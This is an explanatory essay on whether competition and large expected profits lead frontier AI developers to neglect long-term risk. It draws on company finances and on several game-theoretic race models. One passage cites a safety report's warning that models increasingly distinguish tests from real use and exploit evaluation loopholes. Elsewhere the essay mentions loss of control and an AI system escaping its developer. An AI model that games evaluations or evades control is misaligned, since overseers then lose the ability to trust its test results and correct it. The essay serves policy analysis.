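# Do competition and the size of expected profits lead AI companies to neglect long-term risk?

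## The claim and the money at stake

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Researchers call them frontier developers. Their models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the companies sell access by subscription or by usage. Some of these companies also warn that the technology could do enormous damage. Anthropic has raised the possibility of catastrophe if developers build advanced AI without adequate safeguards, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026), a newspaper report on the company's stock-market listing that November.

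Long-term risk here means the risk of harm that would probably come years after the decision that caused it, or fall mostly on people outside the company. Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power or time a developer uses to lower that risk, including the weeks a finished model waits for testing while a rival's model is already on sale.

Many people suspect that frontier developers do too little about long-term risk because they are competing for a great deal of money. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, warned that competition might lead developers to release products faster and invest less in safety research. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cited critics who think that incentives worth trillions of dollars will always outweigh the companies' promises of outside oversight.

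If competition leads AI companies to neglect safety, it should put pressure on people who care about safety as well as people who don't. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI because they worried that it was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and the two companies have competed closely since early 2023.

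### Two claims in one criticism

The criticism joins two causal claims, and either could be true without the other. The rivalry claim is that a developer with close rivals spends less on safety than it would without them. The profits claim is that executives give less weight to distant harm, or to harm that falls on others, when they expect larger profits. A company with no rivals could still ignore a remote danger because it expected large profits, and two small firms competing for a modest market could both skimp on testing even though neither stood to make much money.

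The right remedy depends on whether rivalry or the size of the expected profit causes the neglect. A rule that binds every competitor ought to help if firms cut safety only to keep up with one another. But if the size of the profit is the cause, all the firms would want to escape the rule.

It would count against the rivalry claim if safety investment stayed level or rose when a new rival entered or an old one caught up, or if developers with a comfortable lead were no more careful than those in a close contest. It would also count against the claim if customers paid for safety, because competing developers would then have a reason to provide it. This last possibility is quite realistic, since car makers advertise crash protection, and a business that gives an AI agent access to its records has good reason to prefer one that won't leak them.

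But customers mostly pay for their own safety, and strangers who would suffer in a catastrophe aren't part of the sale. A hazard externality is the part of the risk from a firm's speed that falls on others, and that the firm therefore doesn't take into account. So evidence that competition improves the safety customers can see would weaken the rivalry claim for ordinary product faults but do little to weaken it for catastrophes.

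Low investment in safety does not by itself show that competition leads a company to neglect risk. Its managers may believe the risk is small, or nobody may know what to spend the money on. Showing that competition is the cause requires comparing what the company did with what it would have done under less competitive pressure.

A weakness of the profits claim is that firms with a lot to gain often have a lot to lose. Economists who study banks use the terms franchise value or charter value for what a firm already has and would lose in a disaster. A plainer name is value at stake. If more valuable firms take fewer risks, or if safety investment grows at least in step with expected profits, the profits claim is hard to defend. Liability also gives firms a reason to avoid risk. Mills notes that people who expect a safe outcome point to the civil or criminal liability that companies would face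 over unsafe products.

The word "neglect" is also ambiguous. An executive may see the danger clearly and gamble anyway because the odds favour the company, or may stop thinking about the danger. Economic models describe the gamble, but finding out whether executives stop thinking about a danger requires studying the executives themselves.

### Competitive pressure as a slope

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the rivalry claim more exact by defining competitive pressure as how much one more unit of investment raises a developer's chance of winning while its rivals' investment stays fixed. If *x* is what the developer invests in winning and *p*(*x*) is its chance of winning, this is the slope d*p*/d*x*.

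The slope is flat for a firm that is too far ahead to lose or too far behind to catch up. It is also flat if luck alone decides the winner, since effort then changes nothing. It can be very steep when rivals are level and investment reliably improves performance. As an illustration that is not part of Dafoe's definition, suppose a firm's chance of winning, *p*, follows an S-shaped curve whose slope is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). On this scale, the slope is 0.25 for a firm with a 50% chance of winning, 0.09 at 90%, and about 0.01 at 99%. The firm in a dead heat is therefore under roughly 25 times as much pressure as the near-certain winner.

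What the firm does about this depends on the prize, meaning the extra profit that goes to the winner beyond what the firm would have anyway. With a fixed budget, it pays a developer to move one unit from safety to speed as long as

*V* × d*p*/d*x* > *B*,

where *V* is the prize and *B* is the loss that the firm itself would avoid by spending the unit on safety. Say the prize is $100 billion and another $1 billion of effort raises the chance of winning by two percentage points. Moving that billion out of safety is then worth $2 billion to the firm in expectation. If the firm is far ahead and the same billion adds only a tenth of a point, the move is worth $100 million, and safety is much more likely to keep the money.

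Close rivals raise the slope and large profits raise *V*, so their effects multiply. The hazard externality is the harm to others that *B* leaves out. If executives also give distant losses too little weight, they value *B* even less, which is the psychological version of the claim about profits. Race models describe what happens when several firms reason this way at once.

The definition doesn't depend on the number of competitors, so two evenly matched firms may face more pressure than ten firms spread far apart, and a study that only counts competitors could miss the effect. The definition doesn't require an externality either. Dafoe compares the situation to an auction in which every bidder pays whether or not it wins. Bidders still waste resources, and they waste more when the prize is bigger. An externality makes things much worse, but even without one, a firm could rationally accept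 more danger to itself to stay in the contest.

Dafoe also restricts what "safety" means here. Companies have a competitive reason to do safety work that improves the product, so the work at risk is the kind that does nothing for performance. The two kinds are hard to separate in AI, because a model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell.

### Does the leader take most of the market?

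The gain from winning a market depends on how much the runner-up earns. In a winner-take-most market, the first or largest firm earns far more than the next, even when its product is only slightly better. Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends to work this way. Training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs very little, so the average cost falls as sales grow. One firm can also make several models for different uses more cheaply than several firms making one each. Vipra and Korinek also pointed to the scarcity of chips, data and skilled staff. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several, though they expected intense competition among weaker models. Because a general-purpose model is useful almost everywhere, they thought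 developers might, in the extreme case, be competing for the entire economy.

Companies have a reason to race only if being early brings an advantage, and economies of scale reward size instead. The usual explanations for an early advantage vary in strength. One is that user data helps a developer improve its model. People's questions and corrections show where the model fails, so the firm with the most users can improve fastest and attract still more users. This is plausible, but a rival can buy test data or hire people to produce it.

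The suggestion with the largest implications is that models speed up research on the next model. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic stated in its amended prospectus that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. If such help is strong enough, a small lead would grow on its own, and one early win could decide the whole contest. But the share of code a model writes doesn't measure how much it speeds up research, and a rival with a comparable model gets comparable help.

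PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note by investment analysts, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months but argues that switching costs last. Its main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which it says is so embedded in customers' systems for testing and releasing software that they would keep it even if a competitor had a better model. Anthropic's filing offers some support. Financial Express reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. They clearly weren't leaving, but nearly everyone was buying more AI, so the figure doesn't show how loyal they would be to a supplier that fell behind.

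Other evidence suggests that leads are short. PitchBook estimates that a company loses half of its benchmark lead within a year. It also says that open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek, which anyone can download and run, are narrowing the gap. Estimates by investment analysts deserve only modest weight, but these fit what customers have done.

Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader in mid-2023. In April 2026 Anthropic passed it in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The chief executive of a company that uses AI told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential".

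OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, but customers were less enthusiastic about the next model, GPT-6.2, and annualised revenue at the end of November was roughly the same as two months earlier. This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose article was republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). These sources blamed the model for much of the slowdown. They may be wrong about the cause, but if they're right, one mediocre release can stop growth even at a trillion-dollar company.

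The frontier AI market seems to have few firms and no secure leader. That is close to the worst case for competitive pressure as Dafoe defines it, because rivals are evenly matched and better models quickly bring in more revenue. Each win is also worth less, since a lead of a few months earns extra profit only for those months. A developer can still expect a large profit if it believes a later lead will become permanent, for example through models that do the research themselves. Whether executives believe this affects today's decisions more than whether they are right.

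Vipra and Korinek also saw a possible benefit in market concentration. A developer without close rivals may take better account of the safety risks its models create, because it isn't under pressure to hurry.

### The sums involved

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because it had to file a prospectus to list its shares. US rules require an auditor's opinion on the full-year accounts in a prospectus, but not on part-year figures. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports, from the prospectus, an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, including a $1.5 billion legal settlement, and one of $693 million in the first half of 2026. The net loss for that half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash charge that arose because the company's valuation had risen. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the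 second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially, so outsiders rely on "annualised revenue", which usually means a recent month's sales multiplied up to a year. Media reports in September 2026 put the figure at $70 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) reports that in October the Financial Times cited a figure of about $50 billion from documents OpenAI had shared with its backers. An unnamed person told CNBC that the higher number included gross revenue from partnerships, to make comparison with Anthropic easier. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) says instead that investors took a figure of $40 billion from August and added the 70% growth that OpenAI had told them about. Either way, OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue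 differently, so the gap between them in the table below is only approximate.

The figures for earlier years come from a statement by OpenAI's finance chief, which Storyboard18 reported in *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. OpenAI's valuation is a price from private fundraising, and NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* describes it as a lowered target. The spending plans come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which adds up the plans that the four largest builders of data centres report to their shareholders.

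| Figure | Amount | Standing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | Full-year accounts, which US rules require an auditor to check | Financial Express |
| Anthropic, revenue January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Company filing, part-year | Financial Express |
| Anthropic, annualised revenue, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Company-stated, in its filings | Mint |
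| OpenAI, annualised revenue, 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company-stated | Storyboard18 |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue, end of September 2026 | About $50 billion | Company documents, via the Financial Times | Hürriyet Daily News |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources | Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic, valuation at its listing, November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | Price that investors paid for new shares | WGCU |
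| OpenAI, valuation, December 2026 | $1.25 trillion | Press reports of private fundraising | NDTV Profit |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, capital spending in 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company guidance | Fitzgerald |

At these prices investors are paying about 25 times annualised revenue for OpenAI and 18 times for Anthropic. Most of the money at stake is therefore profit the companies have yet to make. Analysts at Goldman Sachs expect 2030 to be the first year in which Anthropic brings in more cash than it spends, Mint reported. Estimates of the company's value vary widely. Before the listing, the research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at $150 billion, a tenth of its value at the price investors soon paid.

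The companies have also made commitments they can only meet by growing. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is 11 times its annualised revenue. OpenAI has committed around $750 billion by the end of the decade, which is 15 times its annualised revenue. These payments fall due over several years, so the ratios overstate the immediate burden. Even so, a company with obligations this large could get into serious trouble just by losing its lead, so fear of falling behind may drive executives as much as the hope of winning.

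The data-centre builders are stretched too. Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. Not all of their capital spending is for frontier models, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years.

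Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google around 13%, according to Mint, so Google makes some money even if Anthropic beats it. That should slightly reduce how much more Google gains by winning. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. It also describes a trust of financially disinterested members that can elect most of the board. The founders designed this structure to prevent the neglect of long-term risk that the profits claim predicts, but a stock-market listing adds pressure to favor shareholders' financial interests.

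### Why safety investment is hard to measure

All these sums concern pressures that might reduce safety investment. Figures for safety investment itself are much harder to find. Accounting rules do not require companies to report it, and much of it is hard to separate from ordinary work. An engineer may spend the morning making a model refuse dangerous requests and the afternoon making it more helpful, using the same chips. If a developer postpones a release for safety reasons, the sales it loses do not appear in its accounts either.

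Growth also makes safety spending harder to interpret. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. If a company growing that fast had raised its safety spending tenfold, it could truthfully advertise the increase, even though critics would be right that safety's share of revenue had fallen. Neither figure shows what the company would have spent without rivals.

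Researchers therefore use substitutes. One is testing time, the days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is useful because outsiders can sometimes work it out. But longer testing isn't always more careful, since better tools may do the same checks in fewer days. Testers may also learn less in the same number of days than they used to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

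Staff numbers are easier to count, but they depend on who is called a safety researcher, and they are less meaningful at a company where a model writes most of the code. The share of computing power that goes to safety work would probably be the best single measure, since computing is the largest cost by far. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. But only the developer can say how much of the total went to safety, and it has an interest in counting borderline work as safety.

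Another option is to count companies' safety commitments. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most such measures remain voluntary, and what a company writes in a framework may not match what it spends. Outside evaluators could check, but Mills describes doubts about their independence, because some have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with it.

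Studies of older industries can measure harm directly by counting accidents and injuries. This works when harm is frequent and someone records it, as with workplace injuries, though a company can still hide accidents or have fewer of them because it produces less. The method is almost useless for long-term risk, because a developer could cut its precautions for years without a catastrophe, and its record would look the same as a careful developer's.

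## Models of races between developers

Researchers have mostly used mathematical models to study whether rivalry makes a catastrophe more likely, because accident records are not enough to answer the question. In a race model, each developer has a set of choices and a payoff that depends on what everyone chooses. Researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which each developer is doing the best it can given what the others are doing. Such a model can show that the claim about rivalry is logically consistent and which conditions it requires, but not that real companies behave this way.

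### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later authors have kept revising. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

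A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. With no enmity the team doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a company, *e* is easier to understand as the share of the winnings it loses by coming second.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. With *n* teams, each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, so it costs ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

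*s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

More enmity between teams increases what each team gains by cutting safety. With more teams, each has less to lose by cutting safety, because its precautions are less likely to be the ones that matter. A larger μ spreads the teams' capabilities further apart, so a small cut in safety seldom changes which team wins, and teams take more precautions.

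Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern among people playing a simplified race.) When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows. These are the probabilities of disaster that the formulas give when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

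| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving enmity lowers the five-team figures to 20%, 44% and 45%. One exception to the pattern is that adding teams makes the race safer if teams know only their own capability and μ is large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak.

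Surprisingly, information increases the risk in the model. With two teams, the risk rises from zero under complete ignorance to 42% under complete knowledge. If that held for AI companies, publishing test results would be dangerous in itself.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, traced much of this result to the assumption that the highest score always wins. They modelled two states, though the equations would suit two companies, and let luck affect the outcome. A parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably the better performer wins. When decisiveness is infinite, the better performer always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

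In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information about rivals' capabilities has two opposite effects. It leads rivals to compete less if they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they are close. The first effect usually outweighs the second, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races. This result averages over all the gaps that chance might produce. The leading AI developers already know from published benchmarks that they are close together, so the average may understate the danger in their case.

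Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Their version fits AI better, since a company in second place also runs powerful models. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side leaves some of the safety work to the other.

### The price of one month's delay

Gan (2026) tried to quantify the race in the working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* firms chooses what share of its computing power to use for research on more capable models. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

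Faster research shortens the period, but less is then known about safety when each new level of capability arrives. A catastrophe at any firm destroys the value of all firms. If no catastrophe occurs, every firm keeps a value *B*, and one also wins a prize Π. Arriving earlier improves a firm's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it.

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. *V*, the value of a month, is the fall in cumulative hazard when all the firms slow down enough to arrive one month later.

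A single firm that slows down by a month on its own gets much less than this. It accounts for only one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so total hazard falls by *V*/*N*. In exchange, the firm bears two costs:

- Its whole payoff comes a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate *r*.
- It loses ground in the contest. Each month of head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much the market rewards being early. When all firms are level, a month's delay costs a firm κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* of its expected value, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

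The firm stops slowing down when the benefit equals the cost:

*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

Multiplying by *N* gives Gan's condition for racing firms:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

If a rule binds every competitor at once, all the firms arrive a month later, so the whole of *V* counts and no firm's odds change. The only remaining loss from the delay comes from the discount rate, so the condition becomes *V* = *r*.

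Gan's main example has three firms, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ of 0.075 and a prize worth half the industry's value. A racing firm then accepts another month's delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083. Under a common rule, the same firms would accept the delay for a cut of 0.0025, about one thirty-third as much.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
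|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest: the prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% is nearly a halt. Progress continues because the model assumes that the firms' computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount. The version with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine, but it removes much less of the risk.

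The common rule in the table maximises the firms' joint payoff, without counting harm to anyone else. If the model is right, the firms would slow down purely out of self-interest if they could bind one another to the rule.

Removing the contest for the prize lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. A common rule lowers it to 6%, so the contest accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points of extra risk from racing, or 91%.

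But Gan also removed the two causes in the opposite order. If each firm first has to count all the hazard that its own research adds, the probability falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A firm that counts a third of its hazard acts as though every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from winning the prize. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

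None of these percentages is estimated from data. The 75% risk is an assumption Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumed that racing firms put half their computing power into research, and chose κ to produce that share. The discount rate and the hazard externality together account for 0.75 of the 8.3 percentage points, and the rest is attributed to the contest. Executives who underestimate the danger would race just as fast, and in the model that would also count as an effect of competition.

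How much of the gap the contest explains depends heavily on the assumed level of risk. When Gan set the risk at 25%, the contest explained 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second, or 44% on average. Below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push the firms past the assumed research share, so the contest isn't needed to explain it. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, but these surveys aren't specifically about a rapid takeoff, for which Gan argues the risk should be higher. Still, the claim that competition is the main cause of excessive speed is strongest for people who already think AI is extremely dangerous.

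The size of the prize also makes a large difference. If it falls from half to a quarter of the industry's value and nothing else changes, the racing firms cut their research share to about 8% and the probability of catastrophe drops to 49%.

### Restraint by one firm, common rules and openness

If one of the three firms in Gan's model cuts its research to 0.06% of computing power, the other two, still free to choose, cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Similarly, a firm that cuts its research to 10% achieves only 30% of the reduction that a 10% limit on all three would.

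Nor would a voluntary pledge by all three firms hold. At the common rule's pace, each firm would gain by speeding up again.

Open publication works much better in the model. If every firm publishes its capability discoveries immediately, all of them build on the same knowledge, none can get ahead, and the race ends. Each firm's research also moves every other firm forward, so the firm weighs all the hazard it adds against all the time it saves. The firms then voluntarily slow to the pace that a common rule would set.

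This is not a defence of open-weight releases as they exist today. Gan notes that real releases come with a delay, which gives the publisher a head start and brings back part of the contest. Companies also keep some research private, and foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can use whatever the others publish. The model also leaves out people who might misuse a published discovery, because the catastrophe it considers is a loss of control.

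Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model the race continues at the same speed. That conclusion follows almost directly from how Gan set up the problem.

The effect audits could have on safety is less obvious. If they led every firm to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the firms would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%, but under a common rule with the same safety share it would be 4%. Audits that made safety research more productive would also help, though faster racing would cancel roughly 26% to 34% of the benefit.

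The model probably exaggerates this response. Companies in the model get the extra computing power for research by diverting it from serving customers, which earns nothing in Gan's equations. A real company that did this would give up revenue that pays for its data centres.

### Racing for something nobody should want

In most of these models, success is worth having, but Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that firms may race even when it isn't. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. In their model, firms divide limited resources between reaching AGI first and making it safe. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed.

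Achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, safety has become so poor that the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026) that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

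An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of causing disaster no matter who builds it. If disaster happens, every firm loses 100. If it doesn't, the winner earns 20 and the losers earn nothing. Winning has an expected value of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4, so each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out has an expected value of −20, which is much worse than the −4 from winning.

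The example works only because a disaster leaves the firm worse off than if nobody had built AGI. If a disaster only wiped out the profits from AGI, the firm's worst outcome would be zero, and success could never have a negative expected value.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the extreme case of this argument. Because a catastrophe would harm winner and loser alike, the risk doesn't affect each player's choice between racing and holding back, however large it is. This result can hold only if someone is certain to go ahead. If a firm's restraint would make a catastrophe less likely or persuade a rival to hold back, the risk does affect the firm's choice.

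In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan's results are less hopeful but don't contradict this. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one firm makes a big cut, but not by much. When the cut is small, rivals slow down if the prize is large enough compared with the value they keep in any case, and speed up if it is smaller.

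The models differ more sharply on how the number of competitors affects risk. In Gan's example, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two firms, 75% with three and 81% with four, which fits the results of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Polborn, a co-author of the AGI paper, reached the opposite conclusion with a different model in *Competitively irresponsible* (2025). In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more reduces recklessness.

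The claim that fewer AI companies would be safer needs an explanation, and one possibility involves resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. According to UChicago News, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few competitors, because each can put more into both safety and speed. Taxing or rationing computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are few firms.

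### Stopping if the other one stops

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that description for a classic nuclear arms race but rejects it for AI.

The main reason to doubt the comparison is that winning an AI race might destroy the winner. Take two firms that earn 10 each if both stop. A firm that races alone earns 15 and leaves its rival with 5, and if both race they earn 10 each. Any racing also carries a risk of disaster, which reduces both firms' earnings to zero. These invented payoffs give the following expected earnings for one firm:

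| What the firms do | 10% risk of disaster | 50% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 10 | 10 |
| This firm races, its rival stops | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Both race | 9 | 5 |
| This firm stops, its rival races | 4.5 | 2.5 |

At a 10% risk, the firm should race whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 50%, it should stop if its rival stops and race if its rival races, which makes the game a stag hunt, or assurance game. Both firms stopping is then stable because neither would gain by racing alone, but each has to be confident that the other will stop. With these numbers, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a risk of one third.

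*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race over time in which two firms each decide when to stop development permanently. Until a firm stops, its progress raises its own profits and reduces its rival's. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk lasts until both have stopped.

At every stage, a firm can compare the percentage increase in profits from a little more progress with the chance that this progress causes a disaster. As long as the percentage increase is larger, the firm continues whatever the other firm does. Once the chance of disaster is larger, it would prefer to stop if the other firm also stops.

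If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the problem largely disappears, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh proved that development always ends between a lower limit, where a monopolist would stop, and an upper limit, where a firm would stop if it treated its rival's technology as fixed.

Competition can still push development far past the point where a monopolist would stop. In one of the paper's examples, the two firms divide a market whose value grows with the technology, and the hazard grows exponentially. For one set of plotted values, the formulas give a lower limit of about 1.9 units of progress and an upper limit of about 3.5. If technology has no effect on market share, both limits fall to 1.0.

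These results can fail if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. Until the rival notices, the firm that stops first loses business to it and remains exposed to the danger it creates. If monitoring is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. If monitoring is fast enough, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium. Firms may still race past the upper limit because each would rather stop second, but the expected overshoot is only of the same order as the delay in detection.

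Trust matters separately from monitoring. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that will never stop. When trust is low, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster monitoring can make things worse at intermediate levels of trust, because a firm that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

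The second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets companies pause and start again, as real ones can. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and there is no danger while capability stays at or below it. When the hazard of getting ahead of safety is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At a medium hazard both are equilibria, and at a high hazard racing no longer is. Two purely profit-seeking firms can therefore keep to a safe pace without government involvement if the danger to their own profits is large enough.

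Secrecy makes this harder. If a firm can develop an AI system internally for some time before anyone sees it, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so breaking away is more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite result, that information about capabilities is dangerous, because the teams in their model choose once and can't react. Frontier developers release several systems a year and watch each other closely, so a model in which firms respond to what they see is probably the better guide.

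### Releasing too early or too late

The models so far are about development, but *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms release what they have built. Two firms each have a technology and don't know whether it is safe. A firm can release in the first period, which reveals to everyone whether the technology is safe, or spend that period on private, imperfect tests. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. If its product causes harm, it pays for only part of the damage.

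Choi and colleagues compared what two competing firms do with what would maximise their combined profit. Competition can make both firms release their products too early, because each wants the advantage of being first. Being first is most profitable if both products turn out to be safe, because only then does the first firm have a rival to be ahead of. Similar technologies tend to be safe or unsafe together, so early release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

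Sometimes early release is the only possible outcome. In other cases, waiting would also be stable, but each firm rushes because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". A firm's promise to wait could be enough to prevent this race if its rival believed the promise.

Similar technologies can also have the opposite effect. If a rival's release will show whether a firm's own product is safe, the firm can wait and let the rival take the risk. When private tests are not very informative, both firms may hold back even though they would earn more by releasing together. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms typically go from releasing too early to releasing too little, and eventually neither would release even if they cooperated.

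"Too little" here refers to the firms' combined profit. Choi and colleagues find that when the possible harm to society is large, the public is usually best served if neither firm releases early. A standoff in which each company waits for the other might therefore benefit everyone else.

Among these models, this is the clearest case in which competition makes firms more cautious. The result depends on the assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and so prevent any further harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but withdrawal may not be possible for a system that has escaped its developer's control or for model weights that anyone can download.

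### How far the assumptions hold

Armstrong and colleagues, like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, assume that speed and safety draw on the same budget. Their models leave out safety work that also improves the product. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, treats safety and research progress as complements, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. In that model, a state that is behind may wait until it catches up before using a risky technology, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state isn't very capable. If most safety work also improved the product, competition could increase it.

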